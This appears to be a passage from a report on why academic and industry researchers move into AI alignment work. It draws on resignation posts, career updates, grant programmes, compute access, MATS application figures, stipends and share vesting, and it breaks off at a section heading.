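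Recent first-person accounts from students are scarce and mostly short. One of the more informative comes from the PhD student in the study by Bo and colleagues who planned to fit safety topics into an ordinary-looking thesis. The student was motivated by a belief about which problems matter. No event triggered a move, because the student never got the chance to move openly.

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic after completing his PhD because he wanted to contribute to AI safety, and worked on defences against risks from AI, according to Pring (2026), in *Anthropic AI safety researcher says "world is in peril"*. Graduation is an easier time to change direction, since a new PhD has to find a job anyway and has no unvested shares to lose. Sharma resigned in February 2026 after two years, warned that the world was in peril, and said he planned to study poetry.

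Sharma explained his reasons for leaving in *Why I Left Anthropic*, where he mentions internal documents he wrote on planning for high-risk situations and on strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability. Confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. His stated reason for joining comes from a resignation letter, and people writing such letters have an obvious reason to present their original motives favorably. Unlike Aaronson, he had no tenured post waiting when he left.

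Some younger students begin their research in safety rather than moving into it from another topic. Barak's blog carries notes from his autumn 2026 Harvard course on alignment and safety, with brief introductions by the students who wrote them. One, a second-year undergraduate in computer science and statistics, is already researching how the strength of an attack affects a model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around its safeguards. The student doesn't give a reason. A count of movers would leave out new researchers who start this way.

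The timing problem is worse for students considering a doctorate than for professors. In 2021, Krueger agreed with a commenter that if a university is clearly the better choice for a new professor only when human-level AI is at least five to ten years away, the threshold for someone just starting a PhD is more like ten to fifteen years. A student who expects it sooner has a reason to skip the degree and look for a job, even if they share Krueger's worries and dislike of bosses.

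The arrangements that make it easy for professors to try alignment can also leave students with fewer supervisors. The group Bowman set up at NYU started with about a dozen researchers, and he expected to hire another couple of PhD students the following year. Once he was on extended leave, he kept advising research at NYU but stopped accepting new students. Shortly before going part time at Harvard, Barak wrote on his home page that he wasn't looking for students to advise on his own, though he might co-advise some. Krueger, who turned down the industry route, had seven PhD students at Cambridge.

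## Industry researchers on why they moved

Company researchers rarely get sabbaticals, so those who want to try alignment usually have to change teams or employers. Alex Irpan, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini all published their reasons for moving. Irpan changed teams in 2024, Schulman changed companies the same year, and Carlini changed companies in 2025.

### Alex Irpan: a new subject at the same company

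Irpan worked on robotics at Google DeepMind before he moved to its safety team. On his blog, he separates his personal reasons for the move from his research interests and his views on safety, so his account is more useful than most for telling motives apart.

His first reasons were personal. He had been on the robotics team for eight years, longer than his manager or the two managers before that, and wanted a change. He was also curious whether he could succeed in a second field. He had thought about switching three years earlier, but then his team won the MIT Mystery Hunt, a puzzle competition whose winners have to write the next one. Writing it took him all of 2022, and he spent much of 2023 recovering. This hobby delayed his move until 2024, but someone working only from employment records would miss that and might look for a new model or a vacancy to explain the timing.

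His research interests had also drifted away from robots. He had always cared more about how agents learn to choose actions than about the machines that carry them out. He had stayed in robotics because a robot has to work in the real world, whereas a method can do well on a benchmark and still be useless. By 2024 language models were starting to act as software agents, and he expected such agents to arrive before general-purpose robots. Robotics researchers had been moving from his favourite method, reinforcement learning, to imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrations, but people working on language models were finding new uses for reinforcement learning.

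These reasons for leaving robotics would also have justified a job making software agents more capable. Irpan chose safety partly because he is interested in the problem of getting agents to choose good actions, and he says he isn't calculating his expected impact. He also thinks the danger is real. Researchers often train a system on a goal that differs slightly from the one they intended, or miss the unusual inputs on which it fails. For now, they cope by watching the system closely. He doubts that this will work for systems better than the people judging them, or for systems that produce far more output than anyone can check, and he expects superhuman AI in his lifetime.

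He once estimated the probability that AI would "wreck everything" by multiplying his answers to four questions: how likely transformative AI is by a certain date, how likely it is to pursue goals if it exists, how likely it is to seek power in pursuing them, and how likely it is to succeed. His result was roughly 2 percent, which is what answers of 50, 40, 50 and 20 percent would give (these four numbers are invented). Such estimates are fragile, since changing the last answer from 20 to 40 percent would double the result.

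Irpan thought a 2 percent risk was worth working on. That figure is lower than the 5 percent the median researcher gave in the AI Impacts surveys, though the questions differed. Researchers who move into alignment probably come disproportionately from the most worried, but Irpan is a clear exception.

The kind of safety work available had changed. Irpan had followed the subject for years, and had supported effective altruism from about 2015 to 2018 without feeling part of it. The safety research he saw in the early 2010s was mostly theory, such as attempts to define an ideal agent mathematically. He liked the mathematics but doubted it would matter. By 2024 there was a lot of experimental work, which suited his skills better. He also considered fairness research, but much of it was about classifying people, for loans or criminal sentencing, and had too little to do with agents.

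His opinion of the market had also changed. He used to think that the best thing for alignment was to release AI products to customers while the stakes were low, so that researchers could learn from the mistakes. ChatGPT was such a release, but he was disappointed by how little safety research followed. Several gradual changes led to his move, and he names no single event.

### What an internal transfer saves

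Irpan doesn't mention salary or shares, but he presumably kept both, along with access to his employer's computing power. He gave up his seniority in robotics and some of the value of his specialised knowledge. Someone he discussed careers with was staying in robotics because research rewards specialists. Irpan took the argument seriously, but he expected other fields to run into problems that robotics researchers already knew, and he planned to start with projects that used his old skills.

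Under the model of the decision to move, this route suits someone with moderate worries. If p is 2 percent and v is $1 million, as in the earlier invented example, then pv is $20,000. That equals the assumed cost of an internal transfer, so any other attraction of the new work, however small, would be enough to justify moving. A researcher who had to resign and lose her shares, at a cost of $340,000, would need other attractions worth more than $320,000. We should therefore expect many of the people who transfer to be curious and only a little worried.

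Researchers who transfer within a company also lose less if the move fails. Irpan wrote that he had enough of a safety net to be all right if the move went badly, that it might not be permanent, and that he would reconsider if progress in AI stalled. But unlike a professor's leave, a transfer doesn't come with a guaranteed way back, and the company can reverse it. When OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026, it moved the team's seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team's job was to promote the company's mission, so its members weren't necessarily alignment researchers, but a company can disband a technical team too.

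Public accounts of internal transfers seem to be very rare. A researcher who changes teams only has to tell their colleagues, so they have less need to explain the move publicly than someone who resigns from a well-known company. Irpan explained his move because he keeps a blog and thought a new job was too big a change to leave out. Internal transfers may be one of the most common ways for company researchers to enter alignment, but it is hard to tell from so few accounts.

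The closest recent parallel is Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who led its early robotics work and started the team behind its reasoning models. In March 2026 he left frontier research to run a programme on AI "resilience" at OpenAI's nonprofit arm, according to an interview reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. He isn't a mover in the sense used here, because he stayed within the same organisation and gave up research for grant-making. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* that the programme is a $25 billion commitment. Zaremba calls resilience "the work of our generation" in *Resilience in the age of AI*, but that is an argument for the programme and doesn't explain why he wanted to run it.

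### Nicholas Carlini: leaving over the right to publish

Carlini studies adversarial machine learning, or how attackers can fool or exploit AI systems. After his PhD in 2018, he joined the research group Google Brain, which he called a dream job. Google later merged Brain into DeepMind. In March 2025 he announced that he was going to Anthropic for a year.

Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, blames DeepMind's leadership for his move and makes a point of praising his colleagues and immediate managers. He thinks research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that scientists should write papers for other scientists, without publicity or legal hedging. In his view, the leadership disagreed. His reason for moving, like Irpan's, built up gradually, as approval for papers became harder to get over several years and he managed to publish only by forcing his way through.

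He is a borderline case because he already worked on security and planned to continue after changing employers. Security is part of AI safety research, but much of it isn't alignment. His reasons are still relevant because he considered a company, a nonprofit and a university at the same time, which very few people describe doing. He spent several months deciding. Several potential funders were interested in his plan for a security nonprofit. He only briefly considered applying for a faculty post.

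Carlini chose Anthropic mainly because he thought he could have the most influence in the near term at a company that trains large models, where he could affect their design before release. He also believed that he was better at doing technical work than at advising others on it, and that universities and nonprofits needed skills he didn't have. The company was also the easiest choice to reverse. If it went badly, he could leave after two months and only he would be worse off, but at a nonprofit or a university he would need to stay at least two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time.

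This is almost the reverse of the reasoning of David Krueger, who prefers managing to coding and chose a university. We can't tell from these decisions who was more worried about AI.

Academic and industry researchers also see the reversibility of a move differently. Carlini had no tenured post to return to, and for him a university job would have been the long commitment.

Carlini cared enough about publishing to leave a job he otherwise liked, but he moved to another company rather than to a university. He spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior staff, and concluded that they wanted to share safety research and keep product development private. He admits that he received special treatment and doesn't know whether others could get the same assurances. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, a company can reduce z, which measures how much a scientist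 dislikes being managed, by promising to leave the scientist alone. It will make that promise to someone it badly wants to hire, but an ordinary applicant may have to accept the publication rules as they are.

Carlini did not expect fully general AI within two or three years, though he was very uncertain. He wrote that he should probably rethink his whole decision if that began to look possible. Roger Grosse had already turned towards safety because he had come to expect powerful AI sooner.

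### John Schulman: six months at Anthropic

Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, led the reinforcement learning team that created ChatGPT, according to the encyclopedia entry *John Schulman*. In August 2024 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to deepen his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. The word "deepen" implies that he was already doing some alignment work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback serves both alignment and capabilities, so his earlier career is hard to classify as either.

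He told his OpenAI colleagues that the decision was personal. He said he wasn't leaving for lack of support, and that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment. But he left during a wave of similar exits, and Fortune (2024) lists him with seven others who left OpenAI's work on preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Jan Leike, one of the two Superalignment leaders who resigned in May 2024, had publicly complained that OpenAI gave safety low priority.

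Schulman may have meant exactly what he wrote. Wanting to do technical work again is a modest, specific wish that many senior managers must share. But a co-founder leaving for a direct competitor also has every reason to be polite. We can't tell from his statement whether he was being candid or polite, or infer it from the fact that others left for their own reasons.

His next move is more informative. In February 2025 he left Anthropic for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*). He said he had enjoyed Anthropic's research environment and the people there, but had found the other opportunity extremely compelling. He became the start-up's chief scientist, and in September 2025 he and colleagues wrote a post for its research page, *Connectionism*, on LoRA, an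 efficient way of adapting a trained model by adjusting a small number of extra parameters. He has also said that the company planned to release its own models in 2026 (Built In, *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*).

Better ways of adapting models can help alignment researchers, and he may do other work that the company hasn't published. On this evidence, though, his wish for hands-on research outlasted his focus on alignment. That doesn't make his original statement insincere, since people change their minds and get better offers. But a study that recorded his motive only in August 2024 would count him as an industry researcher who moved into alignment, a label that would have been doubtful six months later. Anyone counting movers should check what those people are working on a year or two after the move.

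### Leaving for government, investing or a nonprofit

Geoffrey Irving's experience challenges Carlini's main reason. Irving was already working on safety at DeepMind when he left in December 2023 to join the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where he became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls thinking that he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy, because most of the research he wanted to do seemed to need a company's scale and access to frontier models. In 2026 he called this "a bad take". He now thinks that only some of the research is easiest inside a company, such as work that needs training at full scale or complete access to a leading model's internals. He argues that people at AI companies easily come to believe that the part they work on is the important one, partly because of culture and groupthink.

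He is describing socialisation that he thinks happened to him. This doesn't prove Carlini wrong, because influencing a model before release may well be part of the work that has to be done at a company. But when company researchers say the work can only be done there, they may think so partly because of their years in the job. Irving never mentions pay. He is now leaving the institute for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research.

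Igor Babuschkin said a conversation with the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, prompted him to leave xAI in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired AI co-founder Igor Babuschkin*. Babuschkin had founded xAI with Elon Musk and was responsible for engineering and infrastructure. He left to start a fund that invests in start-ups working on AI safety and on agents, so only part of his new work concerns safety. The Decoder also notes that xAI was facing criticism over its chatbot, Grok, which would have been another reason to leave.

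In a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, is leaving the company* (2025), Babuschkin wrote that he wanted to work on AI that is "safe and beneficial to humanity". He also recalled that he and Musk had started xAI because they felt the world needed an AI company with a different kind of mission. He may have been sincere both times, but if he can give the same kind of reason for moving into capabilities research and for leaving it, that reason is poor evidence of what changed.

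Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, and that the public can't see what is happening inside them. Krueger avoids companies for a similar reason, but Benton reached this view after working at one. Like Irving, Benton was already in the field rather than moving into it, but both show that researchers with the same worry about AI can change their minds about where to work.

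### What public statements leave out

All these people wrote for an audience that included past or future employers. Carlini's post is a much shortened version of a document he sent to colleagues, and he deliberately left out the details of his complaints. Joe Carlsmith, who is a philosopher and not a machine learning researcher, moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he says that he showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. Few people disclose this kind of review, so we can't tell how common it is.

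Journalists sometimes report reasons that people might leave out of a personal statement. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how its models should respond to users in emotional distress, joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) includes her among several people who left over a shift of resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Its account of that shift draws on ten current and former employees. They could speak more freely than someone writing under her own name, but former employees may have grievances, and none of them can be certain of another person's motives.

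Pay is the most obvious reason that Irpan, Carlini and Schulman don't cite, although the companies competing for people like them offer extraordinary amounts. We can infer very little from this omission about whether pay mattered to them. If half of all movers care a lot about pay, but only one in twenty of those would admit it in public, then there is still a 49 percent chance that a mover who doesn't mention pay cares a lot about it.

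People seem to bring up money mainly when it shows that they aren't motivated by it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and hasn't been reported as taking up alignment research. Benton defends a former manager's sincerity by saying that the manager worked on these problems long before anyone could make money from language models. Both points are relevant, and a forfeited share is better evidence than a blog post, but people who moved for money have little reason to say so.

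The people who explain themselves are also unlikely to be typical. In a hypothetical group of 100 movers, 20 moved mainly because they feared extinction and 80 for ordinary reasons, such as an interesting vacancy or a bad manager. If half of the first group and one in twenty of the second publish an explanation, there will be ten accounts about extinction and four about everything else. A reader would conclude that fear of extinction motivates about 70 percent of movers, when the real figure is 20 percent.

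Where people publish adds to the problem. Many of these accounts appear on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment. But most OpenAI researchers aren't on it, according to *Announcing*, a post by a member of OpenAI's alignment team about the company's new research blog.

The date of a statement may not show when a researcher moved. Benton had planned to write about leaving Anthropic at some point, and did so in September because Coxon resigned that week. Several public explanations that appear close together may therefore have been prompted by one widely read post, and the researchers may have moved months apart.

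### Comparing their reasons with the academics'

| Researcher | Stated motive | Trigger | Kept | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | Interest in agents; a risk worth working on | Gradual: software agents and more experimental safety work | Employer | Seniority in robotics |
| Carlini | Open publication; influence on models before release | Growing difficulty in getting papers approved | Research subject | A job at Google after seven years |
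| Schulman | Alignment; hands-on work | None stated | A research career in industry | His role at a company he co-founded |
| Irving | Slow safety research; the role of governments | None stated | Work on AI safety | A company's access to models |
| Babuschkin | Safe and beneficial AI | A conversation with Tegmark | A role in the AI industry, as an investor | His role at xAI |
| Zaremba | Resilience to AI's effects | None stated | A post within OpenAI's organisation | Frontier research |

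An academic could easily have given several of these reasons. Irpan's interest in agents resembles Scott Aaronson's interest in what complexity theory could contribute. Irpan and Sam Bowman both moved when they saw safety problems that suited their existing skills. Both had also spent time around effective altruism, though Irpan is much less enthusiastic about it.

Like Grosse, Irpan and Coxon also took years to act on the argument after hearing it. Irpan watched the field from the early 2010s and joined in 2024. Coxon first read about the danger at school, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), and then worked at two leading AI companies before resigning about a decade later.

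The most visible difference is that industry researchers write more about their employers than academics do. Carlini discusses publication rules and leadership, Schulman the support he received, and Benton the pressure of competition. Grosse and Bowman wrote more about what future AI systems might do. The two groups were mostly answering different questions, so this difference may not reflect different motives. The Future of Life Institute asked academics why they cared about existential safety, while company researchers were explaining why they had left a job, which naturally involves discussing the job. When Krueger explained his choice of employer, he too wrote about bosses, status and freedom to speak.

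If the selection explanation is right, company researchers should talk more about pay and resources, and academics more about independence and publication. Resources do come up, since Carlini wanted to influence frontier models from inside. Pay doesn't, though it may still matter. The strongest complaint about publication comes from industry. Three main cases are too few to overturn surveys of thousands of scientists, but researchers whose career posts are widely read may have more in common with each other than with the average member of either sector.

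A better comparison would include the many company researchers who are just as worried and haven't moved. According to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a 2026 letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. One was OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he warns that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, but he still leads research meant to keep OpenAI at the frontier.

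Pachocki does both because, he says, advances in alignment have usually come out of general progress in AI. He cites reinforcement learning from human feedback and monitoring a model's written reasoning, which became possible only once companies had built reasoning models. Someone who believes this can be very worried about AI and still see no need to change teams. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning and added that the company had no plan yet. Coxon resigned, Hubinger stayed in alignment and Pachocki stayed in charge of frontier research, so how worried they were can't explain their different choices.

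## What researchers do when money, compute and model access change

Another way to study motives is to see who responds when a funder offers new grants, a student programme raises its stipend or a company reorganises its teams. These responses are harder to fake than the reasons people give in blog posts, but they mostly show what had been stopping people from moving, and only sometimes what they wanted from the move.

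### Grants for academics

The largest recent test of how university researchers respond to new funding is the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, at most 7.5 percent of applications. Its earlier programme on the risks of AI as it spreads through society received just over 300 applications and funded 20.

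Many people clearly wanted the money, but the announcement has no breakdown by sector or by experience in alignment. An "institution" can also be a company or a nonprofit, and the figure of 800 counts proposals rather than people.

The institute describes three of the winning projects in detail. One belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit already in the field, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. Another comes from the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who plan to apply mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a good outcome. In the third, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test whether a training method that Silverstein had already helped develop makes a model's behaviour easier to predict.

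The economists and the Stanford pair probably count as newcomers, but probably none of them are movers. The economists weren't machine learning researchers, and a professor can run one alignment project without changing their main topic. The institute also picked these examples to show the range of its grants, so they may not be typical.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, made more of an effort to attract newcomers. Its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, which had a budget of about $40 million, invited applications even from people who had "barely thought about" the topics, and the first step was a 300-word summary. It also offered new professors money to start a lab, and said they could apply even if they might go into industry instead. Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand for funding. Because the first step took so little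 work, the number of applications would measure curiosity better than commitment.

Other programmes are even harder to use as evidence. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. For its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences raised the maximum grant to $5 million. Neither figure measures how many professors changed topic, and some of the money goes to people who have already moved. For example, Schmidt Sciences made Roger Grosse a senior fellow in 2024, after he had started working on safety and joined Anthropic's alignment team, so the fellowship can't have caused his move.

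Some grants have no open applications. The *FAR.AI Grant Program* had $12 million from Open Philanthropy for academics and independent researchers, but considered only people nominated by trusted experts. Its records would therefore not include a professor who wants to enter the field but doesn't know anyone in it.

The 41 shortlisted applicants whom the Alignment Project turned down could be a much better comparison group for its 60 winners than professors who never applied. They also wanted to do the work, and reviewers took their full proposals seriously. As an invented example, suppose that two years later 45 of the winners (75 percent) work mainly on alignment, but only 10 of the rejected applicants (24 percent) do. The grant would then have made the difference for about half the winners. If 30 of the rejected applicants worked mainly on alignment without the grant, most of the winners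 would probably have done so too. The two groups aren't identical, since reviewers presumably funded the better proposals.

Even a large gap wouldn't show that the winners were motivated by personal profit, because a research grant mostly pays for students, staff and equipment. The average Alignment Project award was about £450,000, which could support a small group working on a new subject.

What researchers do when their funding ends will also be evidence of their motives. The UK AI Security Institute originally planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but it later said on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Professors who return to their old subjects when a grant ends may have cared about alignment all along but been unable to pay their students. Those who continue with other money,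 or on a smaller scale, give better evidence of commitment than their grant applications did.

Companies provide some of this academic funding. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. A professor who stays at a university to criticise AI companies could therefore receive a grant that those companies partly fund.

### Computing power

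Academics have very little computing power by industry standards. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 and found that the typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, for days at a time. Very few rented computing power from cloud companies, and 85 percent had no budget for it, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). By comparison, Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs. The survey recruited people by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so its sample isn't random, but no plausible bias would explain a gap that large.

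In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no strong link between computing resources and whether research took place in a university or a company, even though a shortage this severe ought to push researchers towards companies. They reviewed 6,517 papers on foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing power tended to get more citations.

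These results conflict less than they seem to. A study of published papers leaves out the projects that academics never started for lack of GPUs and the large training runs that companies keep secret. Some academics also get access to computing clusters at Google, Meta and NVIDIA through internships and joint projects, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). A student who takes an internship to get enough GPUs for her thesis may be mistaken for someone who has chosen industry.

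Alignment researchers may also need less computing power than people who build models. Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors. In January 2026 he said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that participants had a computing budget of $12,000, most spent far less, and hardly anyone was short. But they presumably chose projects to fit the budget, so their spending doesn't show what they would have tried with more.

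MATS has since offered much larger computing budgets, up to $16,000 a month for people on its technical tracks in early 2027. Perhaps experiments had become more expensive, or a large budget helps attract applicants.

Several schemes now give academics computing power along with money. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing and credits for using companies' models, and Open Philanthropy's call covered similar costs. Because the same grants can pay salaries, we can't tell which part of the offer persuaded people to apply. Funders could test this by giving all applicants the same money and a random half of them extra GPUs. If many more of the applicants with extra GPUs moved into alignment than those without, a lack of computing power would have been an obstacle.

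Such schemes may also miss the academics who need them most. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the most research-intensive US universities had about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023, and used about three-quarters of the computing time. A professor at a small college might be just as worried about AI but not know how to apply. A study of who accepted free computing power would then mostly describe researchers who already had good support.

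### Applications to MATS

Students have responded to new opportunities in large numbers. In an article that seems to date from late 2025, Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. MATS's own recent figures look much less dramatic. This table combines the totals in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* with the approximate dates of each round:

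| Round | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Summer rounds attract more people than winter ones, so it makes sense to compare summers. Applications rose 23 percent from summer 2024 to summer 2025 and 52 percent from summer 2025 to summer 2026. Kidd gave a growth rate of 1.4 to 1.7 times a year, or about three to five times over three years. For applications to rise twentyfold in three years, they would have to grow 2.7 times every year.

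Both figures could still be right, because MATS started out very small. It accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3 percent of those who began an application in summer 2025. With the same number of places, that drop would mean almost eight times as many applicants. If places also grew a little more than two and a half times, applications rose twentyfold. Most of that growth would then have come in the early years, when few people had heard of the programme.

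According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 percent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. The other 1,633 were newcomers, 38 percent more than the total number of applicants in summer 2024, so the number of new applicants has clearly risen. Part of the latest increase may be because MATS had just switched to a central application, in which people chose specific mentors only at a later stage.

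These totals aren't split by sector, so they don't show whether university or company researchers responded more. Many applicants may belong to neither group, including people who start their careers in alignment straight after college rather than switching from another topic. Kidd said that the median participant is 27, that about 20 percent don't have a bachelor's degree and that about 15 percent have a doctorate.

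Applying is also a much smaller step than moving into alignment. In summer 2026, only 126 of about 2,200 applicants received an offer, according to MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*. Rejected applicants may enter alignment another way or stay where they are, and the totals don't show how many do each.

### Stipends and company pay

A computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Training programmes pay something in between. MATS offered $5,000 a month for its autumn 2026 round and $6,400 for the next, plus housing and meals. The higher stipend is equivalent to $76,800 a year, more than the median computing postdoc earns, but it lasts only 12 weeks.

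Pay differs more between employers than between alignment and other AI research. Kidd said that people on the safety teams of leading companies earn the same as their colleagues, and recalled that a couple of years earlier a new hire could expect about $370,000. Nonprofits generally pay less. Kidd estimated that the nonprofit FAR.AI paid researchers around $100,000 to $170,000, though he thought it might have raised salaries since.

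A student who mainly wants money therefore has a strong reason to join a company but no obvious reason to choose its alignment team. An exception would be someone who could get a safety job but not an equally well-paid job on another team. There may be some such people, but safety jobs don't seem easy to get. Kidd estimated that the field was growing by about 25 percent a year, much more slowly than applications to MATS, and said that employers had money but struggled to find good enough candidates.

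By Kidd's count, about 80 percent of the 446 people who have completed MATS went on to permanent work in AI safety. The count includes independent researchers living on grants. This suggests that most didn't join just for the stipend, but money may still have been a motive, because safety jobs at companies pay extremely well. The number who turned down a company job to work for a nonprofit at half the salary would be better evidence.

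Academics can also have practical reasons for choosing an alignment topic. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why researchers were taking up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Professors who chose the subject for these reasons could do excellent work, and someone reading a list of grant winners couldn't tell them from colleagues who feared human extinction.

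### Why more applicants don't show a money motive

Suppose 1,000 students want to join a fellowship because they fear an AI catastrophe. Of these, 300 can live on $5,000 a month, another 200 need $6,400 because they have loans or children, and the remaining 500 can't leave their jobs for either amount. Raising the stipend from $5,000 to $6,400 would increase applications from 300 to 500, even though none of the 200 new applicants would be applying to get richer.

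Another 1,000 students with different motives could produce the same totals. Suppose these students don't care about AI risk and will take whichever fellowship pays best. If the best alternative pays at most $5,000 for 300 of them, and between $5,000 and $6,400 for another 200, the same stipend increase raises applications from 300 to 500.

If a fellowship in capabilities research started paying $8,000, the students who cared only about money would switch to it, while those who feared a catastrophe would stay in alignment. The most useful evidence of motives therefore comes from people who choose between jobs that differ in both subject and pay, and applications to a single programme rarely provide it.

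It is hard to show that a higher stipend increases applications. Between its autumn 2026 and winter 2027 rounds, MATS raised the monthly stipend by 28 percent, doubled the maximum computing budget on technical tracks and lengthened the programme from 10 weeks to 12. It had also moved from two rounds a year to three, which gives people more chances to apply but could leave fewer applicants for each round. If applications rise, any of these changes could be the cause.

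Kidd said in January 2026 that MATS had only just begun to advertise, and the next summer round was the largest in the table. But new AI models could also have alarmed or excited people that year, and news coverage could have led students to a programme they hadn't known existed. The effect of a grant call is similarly hard to isolate, because a funder may announce one in response to rising interest in alignment, in which case many of the applicants would have moved anyway.

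A weak response is just as hard to interpret. If a university doubled the pay for an alignment postdoc and applications didn't increase, researchers might be indifferent to money, or the only qualified candidates might already have jobs at companies that pay five times as much.

### Two people who put their shares at risk

For company employees, the financial cost of leaving depends heavily on the date. Suppose an engineer is promised $960,000 in shares over four years. None vest in the first six months. At six months she gets an eighth of them, worth $120,000, and after that she gets $20,000 worth every month. If the share price stays the same, this is what she keeps and loses:

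| Leaves after | Keeps | Loses | Extra shares if she waits two more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $960,000 | $120,000 |
| 6 months | $120,000 | $840,000 | $40,000 |
| 2 years | $480,000 | $480,000 | $40,000 |
| 4 years | $960,000 | $0 | $0 |

The "loses" column overstates the cost of leaving early. At four months she hasn't done most of the work that the shares would pay for, and a new employer may give her shares too. The last column better indicates how urgently she wants to leave. If she resigns after four months when she could have stayed for six, she must value leaving immediately at more than $120,000 in shares plus two months' salary, minus whatever she could earn elsewhere in that time.

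Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Axios that employees need six months before any of their shares vest, so money evidently wasn't enough to keep him there. He said he quit because AI models were becoming harder to monitor while companies were under pressure to win.

But because he held OpenAI shares, he could probably afford the loss better than a colleague with no other wealth. Leaving early also made his warning more believable, which may have mattered to him if he was trying to alert the public. His decision is good evidence that he took the danger seriously, but it doesn't explain why anyone takes up alignment research.

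Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. At the time, OpenAI's exit papers required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused were threatened with losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, although he has said that the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested shares, so he kept his.

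Kokotajlo could have left and kept his shares by signing. He risked them for the freedom to speak, which David Krueger cited as a reason to work at a university. Coxon gave up shares he would have earned by staying. Neither man was moving into alignment from another area of machine learning, so their cases show what people will give up when they leave a company, not what draws them into the field.

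They are also unusual. An engineer who waits for her shares to vest and then quietly joins an alignment nonprofit won't make the news. Companies could measure the usual effect of vesting by counting departures in the months around each vesting date. If unvested shares delay people, fewer should leave just before a large block vests and more just after. Transfers to a company's own alignment team should show no such pattern, because those employees keep their shares either way.

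The comparison could also use differences between companies. OpenAI has dropped its six-month wait for new employees, while Coxon's account suggests that Anthropic still had one in September 2026. If the wait matters, the share of new employees who leave within six months should have risen at OpenAI after the change but not at Anthropic. This would still measure obstacles to leaving, and someone who left OpenAI after three months might have gone to build more capable models at another company.

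### When companies move people out of safety work

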